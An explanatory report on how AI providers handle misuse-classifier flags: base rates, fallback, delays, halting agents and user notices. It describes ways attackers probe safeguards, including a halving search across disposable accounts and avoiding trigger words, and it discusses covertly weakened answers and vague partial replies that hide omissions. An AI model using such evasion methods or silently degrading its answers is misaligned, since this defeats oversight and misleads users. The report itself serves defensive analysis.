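# What AI systems and operators should do after a misuse check fires

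## What happens after a misuse check fires?

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid some uses of them, such as writing malware or planning violence. They enforce those rules with misuse checks, which are automated tests that flag a request, an output or an account as a likely breach. Each firing of a check is called a flag, and it may be right or wrong. The company may respond by withholding one reply, closing the account or, rarely, calling the police. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*, though that figure appears to include people who signed up from countries the company doesn't serve.

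### The parties

The provider is the company that makes a model and serves it to others. An operator is a business that runs its own product on a provider's model, and the end user is the person who uses the product. A ChatGPT user deals directly with the provider, OpenAI. When a customer uses the help chat on a bank's website, they are dealing with an operator and may never learn which company's model wrote the answer.

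Under this arrangement, the provider can read the text that comes in but may not be able to tell which customer sent it, because all of an operator's customers may arrive through a single account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* therefore advises operators to store an ID with each call and to consider giving each user one, and lets them decide whether to pass those IDs on. OpenAI's equivalent is the safety identifier, a stable label that the operator sends with each request, hashed so that it doesn't reveal a name. The identifier lets the provider act against one end user, when it could otherwise only restrict the operator's whole account, including innocent customers.

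### Where a check can fire

The first place a misuse check can fire is the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. Its refusals are ordinary text, like any other answer.

A classifier is a model that scores text, images or behaviour for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. Providers run classifiers on the main model's input, its output, or both, separately from the model's own judgement. Operators receive a different response when a classifier steps in than when the model itself declines. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier cuts off a reply, the operator's software gets a stop reason of "refusal" and a policy category, such as cyber. The message arrives with the code for a successful request, so an operator who watches only for errors will miss it.

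Running a careful check on every message takes a lot of computation, so providers tend to run a lighter one first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that detects whether a conversation involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies what kind of threat the response poses, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. For some uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing a reply. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply to run a separate check, and resumes if the alarm was false.

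Misuse checks on Anthropic's Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory from earlier chats. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that content the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

Some misuse can't be detected from a single message, so providers also review accounts over time. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries. This can expose, for example, an automated propaganda campaign whose posts each look harmless. Investigators also trace leads from hacker forums and outside reports back to accounts. These reviews usually find misuse only after the AI system has sent its replies.

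### One case from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, Marta runs the network of a regional hospital. She uses a coding assistant from a small software firm, which rents its model from a provider. She asks the assistant for working code to exploit a known flaw in the hospital's remote-access server, because her managers won't pay for the upgrade until someone shows them the danger. Nothing in her request proves that she works there.

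The first steps take seconds. A classifier fires, a second model confirms the category, and the provider withholds the reply. The operator's software receives the refusal and either shows Marta a notice or passes her request to a fallback model, which is usually less capable. The systems also log the time, the category, her safety identifier and perhaps the text itself.

Marta rewords her request and tries again. By evening she has set off eleven flags. A frustrated engineer starts to resemble an attacker at this point, since both rephrase their requests. OpenAI may send accounts that reach a set risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. The signs it looks for include repeated attempts at chaining exploits.

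Human review takes hours or days. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer study, or find a violation. Suppose Marta's reviewer sees eleven attempts to break into a hospital and finds a violation.

An enforcement action is a warning, restriction, suspension or ban applied to an account, and it takes effect quickly once someone has decided on it. Here the provider blocks Marta's safety identifier without restricting the operator's other customers. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, every later request that carries a blocked identifier returns an error. The operator's whole organisation can also lose access after repeated violations.

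Marta appeals, with a letter from the hospital authorising the test. Appeals take days at best, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* currently tells users to expect slower replies than normal. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. Marta may still be blocked, because she is the operator's customer and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Anthropic counted 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in the first half of 2026, or a little over one reversal for every ten appeals.

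Nobody outside has heard about Marta, and these facts don't justify telling anyone. If she had written that she planned to shut down the intensive care ward on Friday night, her case would have gone to a more in-depth investigation. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and such a referral can't wait for an appeal.

### Why a flag is weak evidence

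Marta's reviewer made the easy mistake of treating the flags as strong evidence to begin with. Some arithmetic shows why they aren't.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations are misuse. A check catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. A second review of the flagged conversations keeps 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

| | Misuse | Innocent | Share of flags that are right |
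|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the check | 99 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Still flagged after the second review | 94 | 200 | 32% |

About 99 in 100 of the first flags are false positives, meaning flags on activity that broke no rule. This is because innocent conversations outnumber misuse by almost ten thousand to one, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more flags than the misuse does. If π is the share of conversations that are misuse, T the share of misuse the check catches and F the share of innocent conversations it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

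Making the check more sensitive barely helps, because catching all 100 cases instead of 99 adds only one true flag. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of flags that are right from 1% to 9%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, and concludes that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

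The result also depends heavily on how common misuse is. If one conversation in a hundred were misuse, half of the same check's alerts would be right. An accuracy figure alone is therefore a poor guide to how many alerts are right. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, notes this problem with test sets that are half harmful and half harmless, so it also calculates its results for cases where only 1%, 5% or 10% of texts are harmful. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives an example from detecting AI-generated images. If 1% of images were synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts would be right, but only 13% of the alerts from a combination of several detectors would be, because the combination raised false alarms more than nine times as often.

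A 1% rate of wrong flags may be too high an estimate for ordinary traffic. But OpenAI reports that when the biosecurity group SecureBio tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, so they did not allow the other 4.7%. This result shows how hard borderline cases are, but 4.7% shouldn't be used directly in the table, because the test prompts were about biology and most people's conversations are far from borderline.

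The second review makes a flag in the example much more likely to be correct. A true case is 99 times as likely as an innocent one to trip the first check (99% against 1%) and 47.5 times as likely to survive the review (95% against 2%). Multiplying the initial odds of roughly 1 to 10,000 by the first ratio gives 1 to 101, and multiplying by the second gives about 1 to 2. *Agentic Security* (2026) sets out this calculation for automated security testing and states that it assumes the two stages make their mistakes independently. If both stages are the same model with different prompts, they tend to fail on the same inputs. If they fail on exactly the same inputs, the pair is "one detector with extra latency", and the share of flagged cases that are true stays at 1%. A human reviewer helps largely because people make different mistakes from the model and can read the rest of the conversation.

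The same caution applies to counting flags on an account. Marta's eleven flags all came from one task that the classifier misjudged in the same way each time, so together they provide little more evidence of misuse than the first flag alone.

Some flags are deliberately weak evidence of misuse, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire even on requests that it knows are probably benign. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this practice a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, which makes it harder to evade the classifier with unusual wording. For biology, the margin at first covered nearly the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a revised classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic had therefore decided that its best model could answer most of the biology requests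 that the old classifier flagged.

Other flags are much stronger. When software matches an uploaded image to a database of known child sexual abuse material, the result needs little interpretation. Such matches led to 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US clearinghouse for this material in the first half of 2026.

The severity of a response should follow the strength of the evidence. Acting on every first flag in the example would affect 101 innocent conversations for each guilty one. That ratio may be acceptable for withholding a reply if the harm is grave enough, but it is plainly too high for a ban. After the second review, the ratio falls to about two to one, which is still a poor basis for closing accounts but a reasonable one for a closer look. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about network security. Acting on every signal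 is costly and ignoring signals makes the system useless, so the paper studies policies that wait before responding.

### Aims that pull against each other

Better evidence would make it easier to decide how to respond after a misuse check fires, but gathering it has drawbacks, and companies have several goals that are hard to meet together.

AI companies want to stop harm without disrupting innocent users' work. When researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also led to more flags on benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI similarly warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

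They also want to reveal little to attackers, who can learn from every refusal they see. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards on requests about developing frontier language models. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in June 2026, the company explained that visible safeguards take time to build because they must withstand probing. Hidden ones, it said, could be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguards visible. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also bills for some requests that it blocks before any output appears, including biology requests. Innocent users caught by the same classifier pay too, although the company says it bills for blocked requests only in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest.

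Human review also intrudes on users' privacy. The best protection for someone like Marta is a reviewer who reads widely enough to see that she is doing her job, but that means a stranger reads a lot of her conversations. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and has them work inside secure systems, which reduces the intrusion but doesn't eliminate it.

Companies also want to learn from their cases. To retrain its biology classifier, Anthropic rewrote the underlying rules with advice from experts, adding detailed exceptions for benign uses, and it asks users to report blocks that seem wrong. Such improvements depend on keeping examples of innocent requests that a check flagged, but the users who sent those requests have the best claim to have them deleted.

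## What should the AI system do in the conversation itself?

The system has to respond within seconds of a flag, usually before a person has looked at it. In the earlier example, only about 1% of first flags were right, so the first response should be tolerable for an innocent user. Companies use five responses, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged user | What it denies an attacker |
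|---|---|---|
| Answer the safe part | Loses the detail but keeps general help | The specific steps or figures |
| Delay for another check | Has to wait | Nothing, unless the second check also fires |
| Fall back to a weaker model | Gets a less capable answer | The stronger model's skill |
| Refuse | Gets no answer | This answer, until the next attempt |
| End the chat | Loses the conversation and its context | The same context, until they rebuild it |

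The order depends partly on the task. A full answer from a weaker model may be more useful to Marta than a vague one from the best model.

### Answering the safe part

OpenAI used to train its models to judge the user's intent and then either answer in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this could fail in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. Both asked for the same figures, but o3 supplied them for one version and refused the other because it judged the intent behind the question instead of the danger of the answer.

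Their alternative, safe completion, assesses the model's answer. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full and to give general guidance on restricted ones, without working instructions. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else. During training, each answer gets a reward of h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A thorough but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can within the rules.

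OpenAI rewrote the rules to match. Its policy on illegal activity is now based on whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions. ChatGPT may now outline the methods car thieves commonly use. It should still refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if the information they ask for would otherwise be allowed.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained this way, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also built a pair that differed only in safety training. In that pair, the new method improved safety on the unclear requests and left it about the same on the rest, with a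 small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers who compared the pair on 2,000 prompts rated 90% of answers safe from the model trained with the new method, against 87% from the other. They found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%.

The mistakes also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

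The biggest helpfulness gain in the controlled pair, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious prompts. Some of that gain is due to the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice a higher one. The gains on benign and unclear requests, which matter more to wrongly flagged users, were small. The tests also scored each reply separately, so they can't show whether an attacker could assemble something dangerous from several individually harmless replies.

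Later research applies the same idea with different methods. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives. Its own approach adjusts the model while it is writing, so that it still refuses, but more constructively. OpenAI is also extending the idea to new subjects. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give less detail about past attacks, whatever the user's reason for asking, but will still discuss warning signs and the effects on victims.

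Only the model that writes the answer can do any of this. A separate classifier can't write a partial answer, so it has to hold the reply, stop it or pass the request to another model.

### Delaying the reply

OpenAI describes delayed streaming as an initial, lower-consequence response to a possible violation. The user sees no text at all unless further checks pass.

In June 2026, OpenAI showed users of Codex, its coding agent, a notice that a request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the reply failed those checks, they saw "This content can't be shown". OpenAI told users that such a notice didn't by itself mean they had broken a rule.

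But the delays could also affect requests on other subjects. After many risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI could temporarily check every request the account sent to certain models, and new flags extended the period. Marta might have to wait for help with a spreadsheet because she had asked about an exploit that morning. Users who didn't want to wait could sometimes retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. By the end of July, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* covered ChatGPT, Codex and the API, which operators' software uses to reach the model, and no longer mentioned the faster model.

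### Falling back to a weaker model

Fallback is based on the idea that some requests are dangerous only when a very capable model answers them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the mechanism in the most detail. Suppose Marta's coding assistant runs on Fable 5 and its classifier stops her request.

1. The operator's software receives the "refusal" stop reason described earlier, usually with an explanation and one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, or general harms. Some refusals have no category.
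2. The refusal may arrive before any output or partway through a reply. The operator should treat a partial reply as incomplete and discard it, although a fallback model can sometimes continue from it.
3. The operator can send the same request to another model. If it has switched on default fallback, Anthropic does this automatically and chooses a model to suit the category. The operator can instead name up to three models, which Anthropic tries in order, or write its own retry.
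4. The response names the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model took over from the other. If every model declines, Marta gets the last refusal.
5. For about an hour, Anthropic sends later turns of that conversation straight to the model that answered. To recognise the conversation it keeps a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, without storing the text. These turns carry no new marker because no model has declined them, but each response still names the model that wrote it.

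In Claude's own apps, Anthropic switches models by default, sending offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology and AI-development requests to Opus 5. If users turn this off, a blocked request pauses the conversation.

Routing requests to the weaker model for an hour saves operators from paying for attempts that would probably fail again, but one mistaken flag can leave Marta with that model for harmless follow-up questions. An attacker gets the weaker model too, so fallback is safe only if that model's best answer would be acceptable for an attacker to have. Opus has its own safety checks, which may block the request again.

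A competitor could use a model's private reasoning to train its own model. Requests for that reasoning have no fallback, probably because switching to Opus would only expose Opus's reasoning. Innocent operators can trigger this check by asking for a "reasoning" field in a structured answer. Anthropic tells them to change the prompt and offers a summary of the model's reasoning through a separate setting.

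Billing also varies by category. Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only when they involve biology, the development of competing models or the extraction of reasoning. It uses this charge against mass probing of its safeguards. If the classifier stops a reply partway through, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already produced, whatever the category. A fallback answer costs extra, although Anthropic usually refunds the cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

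Anthropic reports low false positive rates for those three categories, but it also says that a large fraction of biology requests with both good and bad uses may fall back, and it advises against using Fable for professional biology research. The low rates can be consistent with that warning if Anthropic counts a legitimate virology question as a correct hit because the classifier is meant to cover virology.

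OpenAI began with fallback and has since relied more on delay. Fortune (2026) reported the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had high cybersecurity capability, so it treated it as the company's first model at that level. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explained that classifiers would send suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. The restriction applied to accounts, though OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. Affected users could regain the newer model by verifying their identity. At first, only a test version of one Codex program notified users that they had been switched to GPT-5.2.

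By June, OpenAI was instead holding the reply and letting some users choose the weaker model themselves. Its current API rules are stricter in some respects. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an organisation whose suspicious traffic passes a threshold can temporarily lose access to the most capable cyber models, so checks on individual requests haven't replaced wider restrictions. OpenAI also blocks single requests from customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs it doesn't store. It may cut off a reply to these customers partway through, presumably because it can't read the traffic later.

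Delaying the reply for a second check is a better first step than immediate fallback if that check is reasonably accurate. In the earlier example, immediate fallback would give 9,999 innocent conversations a weaker answer. With a delay, the second check would clear 9,799 of them to receive the full answer, and the system could then offer fallback to the remaining 200. The check would also clear 5 of the 99 true cases, so for the gravest harms a company may reasonably prefer to give every flagged conversation the weaker answer.

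### Refusing and ending the chat

A flat refusal makes sense when even a partial answer from a weaker model would be dangerous, or when the user has said they mean harm. It is a poor default for ambiguous requests, because an innocent user loses the whole answer while an attacker can try again. Operators also shouldn't automatically resend a refused request to the same model, which Anthropic warns usually produces another refusal.

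Ending the chat addresses a different problem, which is that a conversation can be heading somewhere dangerous even when no single message is bad enough to refuse. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when someone shows signs of fixating on violence or seriously harming another person. Constantin reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. The plan seems to have taken effect by November, when OpenAI was directing users to a help article on why ChatGPT had ended their conversation or suspended their account over violence.

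Ending a chat may interrupt someone planning an attack, but that person can open a new one, which is presumably why OpenAI added the account pause. It could also make a novelist working on a murder scene lose weeks of shared context, or cut off someone who is admitting to violent thoughts that frighten them. OpenAI has not yet published evidence on how often it ends the wrong chats, and its first report on violence prevention is due in early 2027.

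### When an agent stops halfway

Stopping a text reply is simple, but an agent, a model that works through a task by running commands and editing files, may have already changed things when the check fires. Suppose on another occasion Marta asks her assistant to replace the old remote-access settings on forty servers. After the nineteenth, the agent opens the software maker's security bulletin, which contains sample attack code, and a classifier fires. The hospital now has nineteen servers on the new settings and twenty-one on the old ones, and the agent still holds an administrator's password.

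The most useful guidance comes from OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which covers a related problem. It deals with agents that may have misread their instructions, so its flags don't imply misuse by the user. OpenAI tells operators to send no further actions and not to retry the blocked work automatically. It also tells them to keep records of what the agent did and have the person responsible for the task review its changes. Because the monitoring runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may be complete before the system notices it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it. An alert that OpenAI has registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The same steps make sense after a misuse flag, since the state of the servers doesn't depend on which check fired.

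It therefore makes sense to discard a partial reply, but not necessarily partial work. The operator should keep the nineteen changed files, mark the job as unfinished and let Marta decide whether to complete it or restore the old settings. Reversing the changes automatically would alter nineteen live servers with nobody watching and could destroy records that a reviewer needs.

Another model can sometimes finish the task, but it needs a record of what the first one completed. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that a second model can continue a partial reply without repeating finished tool calls that ran on Anthropic's side. The operator should drop any call to its own tools that never returned a result. In some configurations, the only retry that works repeats finished calls, and Anthropic advises operators to tell the caller about the cost or error instead of retrying silently. Automatic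 fallback suits steps that only read information, such as a web search, because repeating them wastes little money. Once the agent has changed something important, such as a hospital server, a person should approve the retry, because repeating the change could break it.

On large jobs, an agent may hand parts of the work to subagents. Anthropic warns that fallback settings don't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, and that one turn can produce several refusals. One subagent could stop while another keeps editing servers, so the operator should pause the whole job.

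The operator should also suspend the password, cut the agent's network access and stop any programs it left running. This is easier if the agent had little access to begin with. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off, can typically touch only the current workspace when it runs locally, and must ask before certain actions. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells operators to compare every proposed action with the approved scope before it runs, and to "fail closed", so that no action goes ahead when review is unavailable.

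Marta may be able to restart the work after checking it. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to compare the findings with what they intended, and to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. Some stopped chats can't resume, including those run through the API. In that case, Marta's operator would need its own record of which nineteen servers the agent had changed.

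The last problem is that Marta never wrote the text that caused the flag. *Invalid Prompt error despite innocuous conversation logs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an agent that searches documents to answer a question. A policy flag stopped the agent in roughly half of its runs with the same prompt, always after it had begun scanning the files. The timing suggests that the documents caused the flags but doesn't prove it, and one complaint isn't enough to tell how common this is.

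A flag on the bulletin shouldn't count against Marta the way a request for attack code would. But the system shouldn't ignore the flag just because she didn't type the flagged text, since a user can put a harmful request in a file and a web page can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. The reviewer should look at what the agent was doing with the material. If it was only checking which settings to change, the operator can record the bulletin as the source of the flag, remove the bulletin from the conversation and let the agent continue. If the agent had begun to adapt the attack code for use, it should remain stopped, no matter who wrote the code.

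Leaving the bulletin in the conversation could also damage Marta's account. Agents typically send the earlier conversation back to the model at every step, so the bulletin could trigger the classifier again for each of the remaining twenty-one servers. Like her eleven earlier flags, the repeated flags would add almost no evidence against her.

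## What should the user be told?

When Marta's agent stopped after the nineteenth server, it would have helped her most to know that the flagged text came from the software maker's bulletin and not from her. The company must decide separately whether to reveal that a check fired, whether to name the rule, and whether to identify the content that triggered the check.

In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes using Codex to build a tool for exporting customers' account records, an ordinary feature of business software. About a day later, the developer received an automated warning for "Cyber Abuse". The developer appealed and lost, without learning which prompt or part of the policy was at issue, or what to avoid next time. This is one side of a dispute, and the warning may have been justified. But if it was a mistake,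 the developer still can't tell whether the problem was the export tool, the login code or something else that every such product needs.

### What each detail gives away

Telling users that a check fired lets attackers test it by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a user who claimed, perhaps jokingly, to get research requests past Fable's checks by never using the word "improve". But innocent users have even more at stake, because without a notice they don't know that the answer isn't the best the model could have given.

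Naming the rule usually tells attackers little, since they know what they asked for and can read the published policy. It can help them if several checks overlap and the category shows which one to try to get around. Marta can tell from the word "cybersecurity" alone that the hospital's letter of authorisation might help.

Withholding the exact content that set off the check protects less than one might expect, even though revealing it seems the most dangerous option. Suppose a single line in a 1,000-line request triggers the check on its own. An attacker can submit half the request, see whether the notice appears, keep whichever half triggers it and repeat. Ten attempts are enough to narrow 1,000 lines to about one. Marta could do the same, but she would add flags to her own account, while an attacker could spread the attempts across disposable accounts. Withholding the content therefore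 works only if the provider also limits repeated attempts or if the check depends on the whole conversation.

A reasonable compromise is for the notice to name the source of the passage (the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page or the model's own reply) without quoting it. If those four sources were equally likely, this would save the attacker about two of the ten attempts. It would also direct Marta to the bulletin.

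A company sometimes has good reason to tell the user less, such as when it is investigating a group of linked accounts. Banks are often forbidden to tell customers that they have reported a suspicion. But European law gives users of many online platforms a right to be told the reasons for a restriction.

### The Fable 5 dispute

The clearest test of secrecy so far is the hidden safeguard on AI development requests that Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would limit the answer's usefulness, and the user would see no sign of the limit.

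Anthropic described the policy publicly in the model's 319-page system card, but nobody would learn when it had been applied to them. In the original wording, which Willison reproduced, the targets included systems for training large models and the design of specialised chips. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activations and applying a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

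Together, the two figures are less reassuring than the first alone. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been weakened. These organisations were probably heavy users, which would lower the share, but a laboratory among them could still have encountered the safeguard regularly.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, for different reasons, and Goldman (2026) collected several of their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected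 that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared for medical research that depends on AI.

A visible notice answers Lambert's complaint about secrecy. It does nothing for Howard or Neyshabur, whose quarrel is with the restriction.

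Part of Anthropic's defence was that it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they wouldn't stop the people most willing to break them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic later clarified that it mainly had foreign adversaries in mind, against whom banning individual accounts is almost useless. When the company reversed its decision to hide the safeguard, it said that hiding it was meant to let it stay narrow.

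That reasoning is sound but incomplete. A boundary that attackers can't see needs less of a safety margin, but wrongly flagged users can't complain about an intervention they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways to find out whether its false positive rate really was low. Secrecy also probably works worst against the most capable opponents. A rival laboratory can run the same task on several models and compare the results, while a graduate student is more likely to conclude that their idea doesn't work.

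By the next day, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible, and it apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. The company admitted that this would cause more false positives while it improved the classifiers, but it did not quantify the increase.

Mowshowitz argues that the open version is better even if it triggers much more often. If it triggered on 0.3% of requests, ten times the original estimate, the affected users would still get a good answer from Opus and know where it came from. Under the hidden version, people might worry about 3% of requests, and half of all organisations might be suspicious, even though almost none had been affected. These figures are guesses, but it is plausible that a hidden check would spread suspicion well beyond the users it affects. Developers had complained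 earlier in the year that Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool and made it worse, so they had little reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt.

The hidden method could also have unintended effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised after the dispute, notes that early prototypes of it caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic had fixed this by launch, at least according to its measures of apparent distress in the model. A user who encountered such a failure could not have traced it to a safeguard.

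Anthropic was right to reverse the policy. Secretly weakening an answer puts a defect into code or research that the user, and perhaps the user's customers, will rely on. A company can reasonably keep secret which accounts it is watching and what would prompt a closer look, because that secrecy doesn't damage the user's work.

### What unseen switches do to test results

Independent evaluators had trouble even with the safeguards Anthropic did disclose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a change of model in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a tester who read only the answers could credit Fable with work Opus did. Through the API, testers could count a refusal as a failure or retry the request on Opus.

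The way refusals were scored made a large difference in some subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable at 93.18% when Opus answered the refused questions, which put Fable in second place. Counting refusals as failures lowered its score to 55.56% and its rank to 94th. The company's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Both methods are valid. The higher science score shows roughly what a customer with fallback to Opus would get, and the lower one shows what Fable would deliver by itself.

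Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, gives a better sense of what blending can conceal. Its evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed by itself and 17.6% on those where Opus took over. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the switch exactly. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it ran Terminal-Bench, a coding test in which 20.9% of Fable's trials fell back to Opus. Fable scored 84.3%, closer to Opus's 82.7% than to the 88.0% scored by Mythos 5, Fable's underlying model without the added restrictions.

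These switches left a record, so careful testers could separate the results. The original safeguard on AI development would have left no record that testers could see. An evaluator measuring whether Fable could help build a frontier model might have seen a low score and concluded that the model lacked the ability, when Anthropic had suppressed it. That is a serious error for anyone relying on outside tests to judge how dangerous a model is, and running more trials wouldn't correct it.

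Providers should put the name of the answering model in the result itself, where users and testing software will find it. A log entry is useful as a backup.

### How people react to refusals

An honest notice may still be badly worded. The most detailed evidence on wording comes from *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant used four chatbots, each covering a different sensitive area, such as privacy or false information. With each chatbot, they saw two neutral questions and a motive for asking each. For example, someone might ask for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book or to adapt into insults.

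Some participants saw the chatbots answer the harmless requests and refuse the harmful ones, while the others saw the reverse. Each participant saw four kinds of refusal once each and rated all eight replies on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 rated replies. The table shows the difference in points from a full answer, which scored about 5.5 for satisfaction, 5.4 for transparency and 2.3 for frustration.

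| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.68 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with a related alternative | −2.74 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Vague partial answer | −1.41 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Compared with a flat refusal, giving a reason raised satisfaction by 0.77 points and transparency by 1.53 points. This is good evidence for explaining refusals, although people who got a reason were still much less satisfied than people who got an answer.

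The vague partial answer did best on every measure in the table, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it. But they defined it as a reply that appears cooperative and never admits to leaving anything out, and participants largely believed that the chatbot was cooperating. Participants rated a flat refusal 4.18 points below a full answer for how far the chatbot had complied, but the vague answer only 1.34 points below. They even rated the vague answer slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason.

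Participants' favourite refusal was one they didn't recognise as a refusal, which is the Fable 5 problem on a small scale. The experiment couldn't measure the harm this might do, because participants were playing a role and didn't have to use the answers. Someone who needs to recover a phone's deleted messages will eventually find out that the advice was deliberately vague. Participants also liked full answers best whatever motive the researchers had given them, and those with harmful motives generally reacted worse to being refused. If a company adjusts its notices to maximise satisfaction, it is therefore partly trying to please the people it wants to stop.

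It makes more sense to keep the partial answer and add an admission, such as "I've left out the working code." This would probably make users somewhat less satisfied, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that combination, so the size of the effect is unknown. The closest response they tested was a refusal that offered an alternative, but it declined the original request outright.

### Whether explanations change later behaviour

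People's immediate reactions to a refusal don't show what they do later. Reddit offers some evidence, because its volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for companies that have to send millions of notices.

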